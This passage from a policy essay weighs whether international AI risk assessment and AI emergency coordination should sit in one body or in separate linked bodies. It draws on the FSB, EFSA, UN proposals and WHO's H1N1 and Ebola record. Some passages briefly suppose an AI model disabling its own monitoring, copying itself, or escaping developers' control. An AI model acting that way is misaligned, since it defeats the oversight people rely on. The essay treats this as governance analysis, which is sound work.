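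That estimate could become biased without anyone lying. The assessors know which answer would make their colleagues look reckless, and the agency's head knows which answer would help with next year's budget. The agency could also face pressure to be reassuring if it had judged a model safe in March. An emergency team also depends on the goodwill of a few AI companies, and the assessors have to judge whether those companies' safety claims are true.

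*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the history of scientific panels, including the IPCC and the UN's committee on atomic radiation, that separating assessment from regulatory authority "consistently enhances credibility". The conclusion is plausible, but the three panels the paper examines most closely all lack regulatory power, so it has no combined body for comparison. The conclusion also concerns regulation, which is a different job from emergency coordination. Velasco heads AI policy at the UN's digital technology office, which coordinates the AI panel's secretariat, so she isn't a fully independent judge of the panel's design.

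Velasco and colleagues also describe a case in which separation did not protect scientific advice from political opposition. Between 2005 and 2008, more than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agricultural science, which favoured ecological methods and criticised industrial farming. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected the final report, even though the assessment had no emergency or regulatory powers. Governments with large farming interests disliked its conclusions.

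If one body did both jobs, a failed response could also damage trust in its scientific advice. This strengthens the case for separate bodies, because even correct decisions to declare emergencies can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an agency should declare an emergency whenever the chance that an incident is real is at least 2 percent. If it faces ten incidents that each have a 10 percent chance of being real, it should declare all ten, and on average nine will be false alarms.

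An emergency office that acts on 10 percent risks would be doing its job well even if nine in ten of its alarms proved false. A scientific panel that appeared to be wrong that often would lose its readers, even if its 10 percent estimates had been right every time. If one institution does both jobs, newspapers will report after a false alarm that the AI agency was wrong again, and few people will ask which department raised it. A missed emergency would be worse, because many people would see the agency's later account of it as an excuse.

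A false alarm doesn't always damage trust in an agency's science. National weather services publish both storm warnings and temperature records, and people seldom doubt the records when a predicted storm misses the coast. But the public has years of experience with storm warnings, whereas an AI agency might issue its first warning with no track record, and to companies with the lawyers to contest it. Creating two bodies would also do little to protect the science if the public thought of both as "the UN", so they would probably need visibly different names, leaders and funding.

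### Risk assessors and risk managers

Regulators were arguing about this in the 1970s, when American companies complained that federal agencies were writing risk studies to justify rules they already wanted. Some proposed moving the science to a central panel outside the agencies, and Congress asked for a study. The US National Research Council published it in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, better known as the Red Book.

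The Red Book divided risk assessment into four steps. Assessors ask whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm changes with the dose, and how much of it people are exposed to, then combine the answers into a description of the risk. Risk managers then decide what to do, weighing costs, law and politics as well as the risk. For AI, assessors would estimate how likely a model is to escape control and how much damage it could do, and managers would decide whether to ask companies to withdraw it.

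The Red Book's committee recommended against separate institutions, though people often cite the book in favour of them. The committee wanted agencies to distinguish assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it, but feared that moving the assessors elsewhere would cut them off from the officials who had to use their work. Its position is closer to internal separation, in which rules inside one organisation shield its scientists from the people who act, so a supporter of a combined AI body could fairly cite the Red Book.

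Europe created a separate institution after the crisis over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. In March 1996 the British government announced that the disease had probably passed to humans. Ministers had told the public for years that beef was safe, and the ministry responsible for food safety also looked after farmers' interests. A European Parliament inquiry then criticised the European Commission, the EU's executive, for putting the beef market ahead of public health.

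In 2002 the EU set up the European Food Safety Authority. The authority assesses risks and explains them to the public, while the Commission and national governments decide what to restrict or ban. Under the founding law, the Commission also runs the rapid alert network and, in a serious crisis, sets up a crisis unit with the authority as scientific adviser.

This is the best precedent for dividing the two tasks, but it only partly applies to AI. In the BSE affair, officials had to protect both consumers and an industry's sales. An international AI emergency office with no industry to promote would have less motive to hide bad news, though it would still want to defend its own decisions. A bigger problem is that the EU already had a Commission with legal powers to act on the authority's advice, while AI now has an international assessor but no emergency manager. If the Panel stayed out of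 emergencies, nobody would coordinate the response until governments created or chose a body to do it.

Assessing risk is also hard to separate from managing it in practice. Toxicologists often test high doses on animals and then estimate the effect of low doses on people. Several dose-response curves may fit the same data, and the choice among them can change the estimated risk manyfold. Choosing the most cautious curve is a policy decision, even when a scientist makes it. The Red Book committee knew this and asked agencies to write down such choices in advance.

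Assessors' conclusions can also depend on which evidence they use. In 2015 the WHO's cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, and later that year the European Food Safety Authority found it unlikely to cause cancer in people. The two had asked somewhat different questions, but they had also used different evidence. The cancer agency relied on publicly available studies, while the food authority also used companies' unpublished ones. AI assessors must likewise decide whether to use companies' unpublished test results. Before reporting that a model can copy itself, they must also decide how many attempts to allow, how much human help to permit and what success rate counts.

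Hughes describes influence in both directions at the IPCC too, with climate negotiators taking up ideas from the reports and producing new ones that the scientists must then assess. In 2009 another National Research Council report, *Science and Decisions*, urged agencies to involve decision-makers in planning an assessment while protecting the findings from interference. So even a well-separated AI panel would need to talk to the emergency coordinator, at least about which questions to study. Otherwise it might spend a year on risks that the coordinator could do nothing about.

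### Dividing the work on AI

Some researchers think that scientific assessment is already too much for one institution. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) draws on a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The researchers found that people's goals for an assessment conflict with one another. Including more countries makes it slower, covering more topics makes it less coherent, and requiring peer-reviewed research excludes the newest results, which companies often hold.

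They proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a separate yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. The network of national AI institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council (a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies) would host it. The two reports could share experts and hold joint events, but neither should have to wait for the other.

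Pouget and colleagues were not discussing emergencies, but supporters of separate bodies can extend their reasoning. If speed and wide participation conflict in a yearly report, they will conflict far more in a response that has to start within hours. That seems right, but the same reasoning could also support a different division, in which the quick technical group writes the yearly report and verifies emergencies, while the slow political report is handled separately. The argument is therefore stronger against giving everything to one UN body than against combined bodies in general.

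The UN created a scientist-led panel that reports every year on a broad range of subjects, which fits neither half of the plan. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the material on risk and lose the benefit of government involvement. The material on risk doesn't seem to have been diluted so far, since the Panel opened its first report with a warning that safeguards are falling behind. It is still unclear whether governments will act on a report they had no part in writing. The International AI Safety Report has meanwhile continued outside the UN, so there are two assessments, though scientists lead both.

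*International Institutions for Advanced AI* divides the work further, grouping eight functions under its four institutions. Two are the expert commission and the standards organisation, which might also check compliance. A third would develop advanced AI and widen access to it, and a fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety.

Lewis Ho and his co-authors grouped functions where the work overlapped and where existing organisations offered a precedent, but they allowed that other groupings might work better. So their plan keeps the scientific body separate without offering much of an argument against giving it emergency work, which isn't among the eight functions. If governments added emergency work, it would probably overlap most with the work of the standards organisation. That organisation's inspectors might already have access to models and contacts at the companies, while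 the scientific commission would have neither.

### Independence and political backing

Even if scientists have no role in emergencies, there is still the question of how closely they should work with governments. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, while diplomats were negotiating the Panel's mandate. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, with no direct ties to industry or government, would draft the yearly report. A council of 40 states could change the wording only by a two-thirds vote, though any state could add a dissenting footnote.

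Under that rule, 27 states would have to agree to overrule the experts on a sentence, whereas a single delegation can hold up a sentence in the IPCC. But the council would also have to approve the finished report, by a two-thirds vote if it couldn't reach consensus, so 14 states could block publication. Morse and colleagues accepted some political influence because they expected governments to take more notice of a report they had endorsed themselves.

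The General Assembly left the council out. *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Oweke, describes the decision as contentious. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The bloc wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any route for government influence.

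Governments agreed much more easily on keeping technology companies at a distance, but four of the Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms. Governments also could not agree on how the Panel should work, so its leaders had to write their own rules of procedure. Oweke argues that too much government involvement makes a panel lose its scientific credibility, while complete isolation can make its findings irrelevant to policy.

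The Panel already has to defend its independence, even though it has no emergency duties. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, objects that the first report smoothed over disagreements among the experts, and calls for more detailed disclosure about individual members. It does not accuse the Panel of being captured.

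Emergency powers would make that harder. Diplomats fought over a panel that can only write reports. If the panel could also declare an emergency, and so cut the value of a country's leading AI company by billions, governments would want votes, vetoes and their own people in senior posts. Some of that control would extend to the scientists, even if rules separated them from the emergency staff. Governments would fight just as hard over a separate emergency office, and might leave it without a director for months, but the scientists could keep publishing.

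## The case for linked bodies and for existing organisations

A government could agree with one side that whoever declares an AI emergency needs scientists within reach, and with the other that those scientists shouldn't have to defend the declaration afterwards. Three designs try to meet both concerns. The first is a single body that keeps its advisory and emergency work separate, and the second is a pair of linked bodies. In the third, governments create no new crisis body and instead name an existing agency to lead on each type of crisis. The WHO, for example, would lead if someone used AI to start an epidemic.

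### Separating staff inside one organisation

Any agency can promise that its scientists are independent, so internal separation needs rules whose violations outsiders can see. The important rules cover appointments, money, publication and the power to declare an emergency.

If the agency's director-general could hire and dismiss the chief scientist, the scientists would work for the person whose decisions they may have to criticise. Member states could instead appoint the chief scientist for a single term of, say, six years, and allow dismissal only for misconduct. With no second term to win, the chief scientist would have less reason to please governments. The chief scientist would also control hiring and promotion in the science division, so junior researchers' careers wouldn't depend on the emergency staff.

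The science division would need its own multi-year budget, which the director-general couldn't divert during a crisis. Emergency work would draw on a separate reserve fund. The agency would also have to protect the scientists' time, or the emergency staff could take over the division without spending its money. It might let the emergency staff borrow up to a third of the scientists for up to a month, after which the chief scientist would have to approve any extension.

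American law has a working model for independent publication. The US Department of Energy manages the country's emergency oil reserve and contains the Energy Information Administration, which publishes energy statistics and forecasts. Under the 1977 law that created the department, the head of that agency doesn't need another official's approval for what its reports say. An AI agency could adopt the same rule and announce its publication dates a year ahead, so that any delay would be obvious. If the emergency staff wanted to keep a detail secret because attackers could use it, they could ask in writing for it to be withheld for up to 90 days, and the agency would note the omission in the report.

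Only the director-general would declare an emergency, using the member states' threshold and the scientists' written estimate of the probability. Once the danger had passed, the agency would publish the estimate and the reasons for the decision. Outsiders would run the inquiry, since the agency's scientists would have advised on the response.

These rules would reduce the pressure on scientists but wouldn't protect their reputation after a false alarm. Member states could also weaken the rules after an inconvenient report. But the emergency staff would keep quick access to people who know the models, which is probably the best reason for having one organisation.

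### The Financial Stability Board

The WHO and the IAEA both assess risks and coordinate responses to emergencies, but each has a treaty and a large staff. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) does something similar without a treaty or a large staff. The G20, a forum of large economies, created the FSB in 2009, after the financial crisis. The FSB's members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and it regularly looks for weaknesses that could spread from one country's financial system to another's.

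In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors rushed to sell assets and some markets nearly stopped working. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) divided its work among its committees, as its chair, Randal Quarles, explained in a letter to G20 ministers on 11 April (Financial Stability Board, 2020). One standing committee assessed vulnerabilities, asking, for example, whether the financial system could keep lending to households and businesses, and whether investment funds could repay departing investors without selling assets in a hurry. Another ran a daily exchange of information about what governments were doing. Members had reported about 850 measures since mid-March, roughly 30 a day, and the FSB passed daily updates to the 70 countries in its regional groups.

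Members also agreed on common principles, set out in the Financial Stability Board's *COVID-19 pandemic financial stability implications and policy measures taken* (2020). They would use the flexibility in existing international standards, avoid rolling back reforms, and coordinate the later removal of temporary measures. Without this agreement, a country might have loosened its banking rules simply because it expected its neighbours to.

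So one body can both assess a crisis and coordinate the response, at least when its members already know one another. But the FSB didn't rescue the markets. Quarles gave much of the credit for easing the first wave of volatility to support from central banks, which acted under their own laws with their own money. It is hard to tell how much worse the crisis would have been without the daily exchange.

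The letter also gives some support to the worry that an adviser will defend its own work. Quarles wrote that the financial system had entered the pandemic stronger than ever, largely because of the work of the FSB and the international community. He also pointed to possible weaknesses in non-bank finance, which includes investment funds. In a later review, the FSB went further and called for more work to make that sector resilient, as Mondaq's *Pulling Shadow Banking Out of the Shadows* recounts. The FSB could therefore criticise the system it helped to build, although its first account was rather flattering.

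The FSB isn't a good precedent for internal separation. It divides the work between two committees, but their members come from the same kinds of ministries, central banks and regulators, and the *FSB Charter* lists standing committees as parts of one structure. The FSB has no separate group of independent scientists to protect.

The FSB's small membership makes it quick. It brings together the G20 countries and a few other financial centres, such as Singapore and Switzerland, according to Digital Watch's *Financial Stability Board*. Decisions require consensus, as the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance* explains, but members can exchange information every day without needing a decision. An AI board of the same size could include the United States and China, the governments closest to most of the leading developers.

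Most countries, however, have no vote in the FSB. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues published by the British think tank Chatham House, points out that poorer countries hurt by the 2008 financial crisis had little influence over the rules that followed. Small membership would be an even bigger problem for scientific assessment, because a report from some two dozen governments would be hard to present as the world's account of AI risk. The FSB is therefore a better model for coordinating a response than for advising every government.

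Under the *FSB Procedural Guidelines* (2021), the FSB's decisions also have no legal force. This matters less in finance because the members can already give orders to banks in their own countries. Governments have much less control over AI. In August 2026 the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned that G20 countries lack systems to manage the deployment of advanced AI models, according to Reuters' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026). If an AI board copied the FSB today, many of the officials on its emergency calls would have no power to make a company withdraw a model.

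### A stability board for AI

Ian Bremmer, who runs the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the company Inflection AI, took the FSB as a model anyway. *The AI Power Paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) called for at least three institutions. A scientific body like the IPCC would advise governments, and a second arrangement would manage the rivalry between the United States and China. The third, which they called the Geotechnology Stability Board, would try to prevent AI-related crises and respond to any that occurred. National regulators would support it, and it would communicate directly with the biggest technology companies.

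Bremmer and Suleyman wanted their board to have a power that the FSB lacks. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. Governments won't let the FSB bind them on banking, so they seem unlikely to grant this power to a new body. A takedown might also come too late, because people who had already downloaded the model would still have their copies. Bremmer and Suleyman themselves stress how easily AI models can be copied or stolen.

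*Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023) justified having several institutions by arguing that the risks were too varied for any single governance regime to deal with. That is a good argument for using different tools, but one organisation can have several. The proposed board would overlap with the proposed scientific body, since the FSB's job includes assessing vulnerabilities. Suleyman also had a commercial interest in the plan, because it would give AI companies a part in making the rules, though states would keep the final veto.

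Bremmer and Suleyman expected the institutions to work together but didn't say how. Suppose the scientific body learned on a Friday night that a model could disable its own monitoring. Their plan doesn't specify whether the body should tell the board, how much it could reveal, or whether anyone at the board would be on duty.

### What the link would have to contain

An agreement between linked bodies has to settle in advance what triggers a response and how the bodies will handle data, staff, liaison and joint exercises. Asteroid warning already relies on such links between astronomers who confirm a threat and space agencies that plan a response.

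Separate triggers for a call between the two bodies and for a public declaration would probably work better than a single trigger, because a call costs very little and a declaration can cost billions. The formula for declaring an emergency also works for a call. If missing an emergency would be a thousand times as harmful as an unnecessary call, the two bodies should talk once the probability of an emergency reaches about 0.1 percent, well before the 2 percent that might justify a declaration.

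Nobody can measure a 0.1 percent probability at short notice, so the agreement would list observable events. It might require one body to call the other whenever a developer fails to stop one of its own systems within two hours, or when investigators find the same unauthorised agent in three countries. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend conditions like these for national emergency powers, with courts and transparency rules to prevent abuse. A fixed list will miss some surprises, so either body should also be able to call the other for any reason it thinks serious.

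The UN's Panel works from published research, so it would have few secret files to give the coordinator, but its members could say which models had shown a similar ability and which safeguards had failed in tests. The coordinator would have more valuable data to share. After an emergency, it would give the assessors the logs by a fixed date, with details that could help an attacker removed. Companies would have to agree to this beforehand, because they hold most of the information. Where competition makes them unwilling, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest anonymised or combined reports. Readers couldn't use these to check a single incident, but they could learn how often a type of safeguard was failing.

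Sharing staff is harder than sharing files. The UN has outlined one solution, a roster of specialists whose employers agree in advance to release them as soon as a crisis begins. An AI version would also need security clearances and a rule on who pays. Scientists on loan would take instructions from the coordinator, and afterwards would stay out of any assessment of its performance.

Each body would also have a liaison officer, who could attend the other's meetings but not vote, and a deputy to cover nights and holidays. Much of the job would be explaining one body's terms to the other, such as by asking the assessors what probability they meant by "unlikely" and passing on the number.

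Joint exercises would show whether any of this worked. Wilkinson and colleagues interviewed crisis experts, who valued scenario exercises highly. A useful exercise would start without notice on a Sunday and end only when someone reached a person able to withdraw the model. It would probably reveal mundane problems, such as an old phone number or a scientist whose clearance had lapsed, which are much easier to fix before an emergency.

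All this depends on two institutions staying committed to an agreement they may not use for years. If one stopped sending people to exercises, the other could complain but couldn't order it to take part. A director-general in charge of both functions could give that order, which is an advantage of a combined body. Governments could reduce the problem by making part of each body's funding depend on taking part in an annual exercise with published results.

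### A lead agency for each crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues are sceptical about building new institutions in the present political climate. They studied the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, and concluded that countries cope best when institutions, experts and monitoring already exist. Their main concern was how a crisis could lead to lasting rules, but several of their proposals are about the response itself. They suggest that the FSB extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and that the UN's digital technology office write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders.

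They also want governments to draft agreements before a crisis and keep them ready. American-led negotiators had drafted limits on hydrofluorocarbons years before governments adopted them in Kigali in 2016, and having that draft sped up the final agreement. A draft protocol on AI emergencies would also speed up agreement, but it wouldn't help much in the first few hours of an emergency unless officials had practised using it.

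A list of lead agencies might look like this.

| Type of crisis | Likely lead | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic that someone started with AI's help | WHO | Little expertise in AI models |
| AI-driven shock to financial markets | FSB | No power to give orders |
| Radiation emergency after an AI failure | IAEA | Little expertise in AI models |
| AI-driven cyberattack | National cyber agencies | No agreed international lead |
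| Loss of control of an AI system | None; the network of AI institutes has the closest skills | No emergency mandate |

Existing agencies have an advantage because many early decisions depend more on the harm than on its cause. Doctors facing an engineered virus need laboratories, masks and hospital beds whether or not an AI system helped to design it. The WHO already knows which ministries to call about those things, and a new AI agency would need years to learn this.

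Financial authorities have already begun to treat AI as part of their job. In an August 2026 letter to the G20, Bailey called cyber risk from frontier AI the financial system's "most immediate concern" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern' to global financial system*). He told banks and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits many firms at once or spreads through technology they share. An AI agency would need financial regulators' help to work out what such a failure would do to payments.

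However, the table lists no international lead for cyberattacks or loss of control, where the AI system itself would be hardest to understand and stop. Wilkinson and colleagues think the network of national AI institutes is most likely to host rapid-response teams, and would give the institutes formal emergency roles alongside their research. That would combine the two tasks again within the institutes, which would then need some of the rules for internal separation. The teams might also come only from allied countries, which already share intelligence. If a crisis involved Chinese models or servers, the teams would have to rely on the diplomatic back-channels that the paper also recommends.

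Crises can also spread from one agency's field to another's. An AI agent that broke into hospitals might bring down a payment network the next day, and the WHO and the FSB would each see part of the problem. In the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), Secretary-General António Guterres asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene an "Emergency Platform" in such cases. The platform would be a set of procedures rather than a permanent organisation, and would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and experts for a limited time. The staff roster described above comes from this plan.

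The Secretary-General would decide when to convene the platform, after consulting the president of the General Assembly, the agencies concerned and others. He would consider the shock's severity and reach, how many sectors it affected, and whether an existing agency could cope. Agencies would keep their mandates and run the practical work, while the platform supplied political leadership. The brief's examples of possible shocks included large-scale disruption in cyberspace but not AI as such. Guterres wrote of convening the platform "automatically", but the consultations could easily take a day or more. That delay might be acceptable in a food crisis but too long when responding to a fast-moving AI agent.

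Governments agreed to much less. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, they asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response "within existing authorities" and in consultation with them. According to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, which tracks this work, officials had set up an internal task team and prepared a short paper by mid-2025. They were due to consult governments in the last quarter of that year. The Pact did not settle who could trigger an emergency platform or who would pay for it. Shortly before it was adopted, the Stimson Center, an American think tank, had warned in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024) that any agreement would leave both questions open.

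This is discouraging for anyone who hopes the UN could coordinate responses to AI emergencies, since the proposed platform had no permanent staff and didn't threaten any agency's mandate. But the proposal covered every kind of global shock, and some governments may have feared how a future Secretary-General would use it. Those governments might accept a narrower protocol for AI incidents, particularly if it only required people to talk.

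### What the UN's advisers recommended

The UN AI Advisory Body also preferred to connect institutions. Its final report, in September 2024, ends with a discussion of an international AI agency, a topic included in its terms of reference. The advisers did not recommend creating one at that stage. They thought nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and they had found little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation. They were also looking for steps the UN could take within a year.

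They recommended a network instead, with a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, several smaller initiatives and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to connect them. The office's proposed duties included supporting the panel and advising the Secretary-General, but not handling emergencies. Governments could use the dialogue to voluntarily share information about incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

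The advisers suggested that governments might reconsider an agency if risks became more acute, for example if developers seemed likely to build systems that nobody could control or contain, if people deployed systems that nobody could trace to an owner, or if signs of "superintelligence" appeared. An agency could then set standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, verify compliance and promote peaceful uses. It could also coordinate "accountability, emergency responses and remedies for harm". The advisers listed emergency work with the other functions and did not say it would be harder.

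Scientific assessment isn't on that list. The advisers wrote that the panel could itself evolve as risks grew, so the agency would most naturally have been a separate body linked to the panel. But they listed only what an agency might do, and monitoring dangerous systems is close to assessing them. The final report neither endorses a combined body nor rules one out.

The UN AI Advisory Body warned that waiting for a threat to appear could make any response too late, yet it would have governments start negotiating an agency only after worrying signs had appeared, and those negotiations could take years. It also named no one to judge whether the conditions had been met, although it suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question. After the Hugging Face breach of 2026, governments could reasonably disagree about whether uncontrollable systems were now a real prospect.

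Bremmer was one of the two rapporteurs of the UN AI Advisory Body. Its final report praises the FSB as nimble and as an example of managing risk without a treaty, but doesn't propose his stability board. Such a board might have been a middle option between a treaty agency and an office with no emergency duties, and governments could still create one without waiting for the UN.

### Who would be in charge

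Critics say networks leave nobody in charge, because each agency can assume another is dealing with the problem. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is a fair example of what can go wrong. The malicious software locked files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded payment. Wilkinson and colleagues report that some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice hadn't reached them early enough. An independent researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address. Wilkinson and colleagues think little international governance followed because no institution had jurisdiction or procedures ready. Informal cooperation between companies and officials did work quickly, but an AI agent that could change its behaviour might not have had such a simple weakness.

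Part of the objection rests on a standard that no international body could meet. No AI agency would command the American or Chinese government, just as the Financial Stability Board commanded no one in 2020. Countries and companies would carry out the response under national laws.

Someone must still have sole responsibility for taking the first report, deciding whether the event is real, declaring an emergency and speaking to the public. A network could assign these tasks with a short set of rules. One duty desk would receive every report and lead by default until it handed the case, in writing, to the WHO, the FSB or another agency. If two agencies wanted the lead, or neither did, one named official would have an hour to choose. The official might choose badly but could correct the mistake later, and the agencies would lose less time than if they argued over who should lead.

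Such a desk would cost little compared with a full agency, but governments would have to create it. Health and financial agencies could keep handling the crises they know, while the desk's small permanent staff would take the first call and lead the response when an AI system is out of control. The network of AI institutes could host the desk, and the UN's Panel could supply scientists through a written agreement. If governments relied on existing agencies alone to save money, a developer that lost control of an AI agent would still have no agreed number to call.

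## Does running emergencies compromise scientific advice? The record in public health

The World Health Organization (WHO) has done both jobs since 1948. Its scientists review evidence and write guidance for doctors and ministries, while its emergency staff confirm outbreaks, alert governments and send people to help. If running emergencies damages scientific advice, WHO's record should show signs of it by now.

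The WHO has made mistakes. Critics accused it of overreacting to a flu pandemic in 2009. It declared an Ebola emergency months late in 2014, and it was slow to accept that COVID-19 spreads through the air. But a combined body can fail for reasons unrelated to combining the tasks. Some of these failures came from the WHO's weak powers, and some from political pressure that a separate scientific adviser would also have faced.

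### How the WHO declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after the SARS outbreak, and the new version took effect in 2007. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. If the WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, it asks the government to confirm the report, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

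The main alarm is a "public health emergency of international concern", which has three criteria (Hemmat et al., 2025). The event must be extraordinary, put other countries at risk through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response.

The WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern, after consulting the affected government and considering advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. If the Director-General and the government can't agree within 48 hours, the committee gives its view on whether there is an emergency, but the Director-General still decides. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox, although nine committee members opposed it and six supported it.

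After declaring an emergency, the Director-General can recommend measures such as screening travellers at airports. Countries don't have to follow these recommendations, and those that break the regulations' binding rules face no enforceable penalty. The WHO must also keep much of the information it gets from governments confidential until it declares an emergency or confirms that the disease is spreading internationally, unless one of a few other exceptions applies.

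The Director-General therefore leads both the scientists who assess an outbreak and the staff who respond to it, and depends on governments for election and any second term. WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), the official review of the 2009 flu response, describes the organisation as both "a moral voice for global health" and "a servant of its Member States".

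### H1N1 in 2009

In April 2009, laboratories identified a new flu virus, H1N1, in people in Mexico and the United States. Margaret Chan, then the Director-General, declared the first emergency under the new regulations on 25 April. On 11 June she raised the WHO's separate pandemic scale to its top level, Phase 6, because the virus was spreading in several parts of the world. Some governments had vaccine purchase contracts that took effect at Phase 6.

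The pandemic was much milder than many experts had feared, and several governments ended up with vaccine they didn't need. Critics said the WHO had exaggerated the danger to help drug companies. Chan described this as an accusation of declaring a "fake pandemic" to benefit industry, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Nears Final Review of WHO Performance on H1N1 Pandemic* (2011).

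The review committee, made up of outside experts led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, rejected that charge. It had full access to internal documents, interviewed staff, advisers and company representatives, and found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced any decision. Chan had held off declaring Phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable. The WHO had proposed the review and its staff supported the committee's work, but the committee held its hearings in public and criticised the organisation at length.

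It also found that the early evidence had been alarming. Of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41 percent of those died. The WHO's advisers were not the only ones who expected a worse pandemic. In August 2009, the US president's science advisers described a scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle and top of that range later proved about five times too high.

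The committee criticized the WHO most strongly for secrecy and muddle. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser to it had declared potential conflicts of interest. The WHO judged none of them serious enough to exclude anyone, but it published neither the interests nor the members' names until the pandemic ended in August 2010. It withheld them to protect the experts from outside pressure, but this made people suspect it had something to hide. Before one important move to a higher level on the pandemic scale, WHO leaders consulted only part of the Emergency Committee.

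The WHO also lacked a clear measure of how severe the pandemic was. Its official definition of a pandemic depended only on how far a disease had spread, yet one of its web pages described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Staff revised the page without explanation, and critics concluded that the WHO had changed the definition so that it could declare a pandemic.

Combining the tasks probably made this confusion worse. Phase 6 was both a scientific description of where the virus was spreading and the signal that started vaccine contracts, so a correction to the science looked like an attempt to start the contracts. A separate scientific body could have described the virus's spread and severity while an emergency office decided how to respond. That would have worked only if governments had tied their contracts to the office's decision rather than the scientists'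 scale.

The secrecy has less to do with combining scientific advice and emergency response. The WHO already kept the names of other expert committees' members confidential until their meetings ended, a practice that mattered far more for a committee that served for over a year than for one that met for a day. The WHO could have published the names sooner without any new powers. A separate panel would also have struggled to find leading flu experts with no ties to vaccine makers, just as a panel on AI struggles to find experts with no ties to AI companies.

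### Ebola in 2014

The WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea in March 2014. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, didn't declare an international emergency until 8 August, by which time four West African countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. By the following May, the epidemic had killed more than 11,000 people, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response* (2015).

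The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts led by Barbara Stocking, called the delay unjustifiable. Experienced staff at headquarters, in the African regional office and in the field had sent warnings, but either these didn't reach senior leaders or the leaders didn't see how serious they were. Governments in the affected countries had at first denied some of the cases. The WHO's leaders worried about challenging those governments and harming their economies, and seem to have hoped that good diplomacy would be enough.

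The panel blamed part of the delay on the WHO's "technical, normative culture", meaning one suited to writing standards and guidance but not to running a large emergency in several countries or confronting governments. In 2014, the WHO's advisory habits seem to have slowed its emergency response, whereas most people who worry about combined bodies expect emergency work to harm the science.

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) gave much stronger warnings, and by June it was saying publicly that the epidemic was out of control. MSF was also responding to the outbreak while assessing it. Unlike the WHO, it had many staff treating patients and no member governments to offend. This suggests that independence from governments mattered more than separating assessment from response. But MSF could speak freely partly because it had no authority to declare an emergency, and a mistaken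 warning from a charity would have done much less damage to trade and travel.

The WHO's weak powers also mattered. More than 40 countries restricted travel or trade beyond what the WHO had recommended, and few explained why to the WHO. A government that expects such restrictions has a good reason to hide an outbreak. The panel wanted officials to consider penalties for unjustified restrictions. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) disagreed, arguing that countries had ignored the rules because the WHO and the affected states hadn't met their own obligations. Either way, moving the scientists to another organisation would not have given anyone more power over a government that closed its border.

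The panel also attributed the delay over Ebola partly to earlier criticism from governments and others of the WHO's decision to declare an emergency over H1N1. This bears directly on the case for separate bodies. CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal, went further in its account of the panel's findings, describing the WHO as still "smarting" from complaints that it had been alarmist.

### An illustration of how blame could move the threshold

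The earlier formula for declaring an emergency, F / (F + M), included the cost of declaring only when the alarm proved false. But declaring an emergency reduces trade and travel even when the danger is real. If that cost is C and declaring prevents a loss L, the Director-General should declare once the probability of disaster, p, exceeds C/L. With C = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 2 percent, almost the same as before.

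Now suppose that politicians and newspapers blamed the Director-General for the last false alarm. A declaration still causes the world a loss of 1, but to the Director-General, C now feels like 5. The threshold rises to 5/50, or 10 percent. If an outbreak has a 5 percent chance of becoming a disaster, the Director-General will wait, accepting an expected loss of 2.5 to avoid a loss of 1. If the probability doubles every week, it takes about 16 days to climb from 2 percent to 10 percent.

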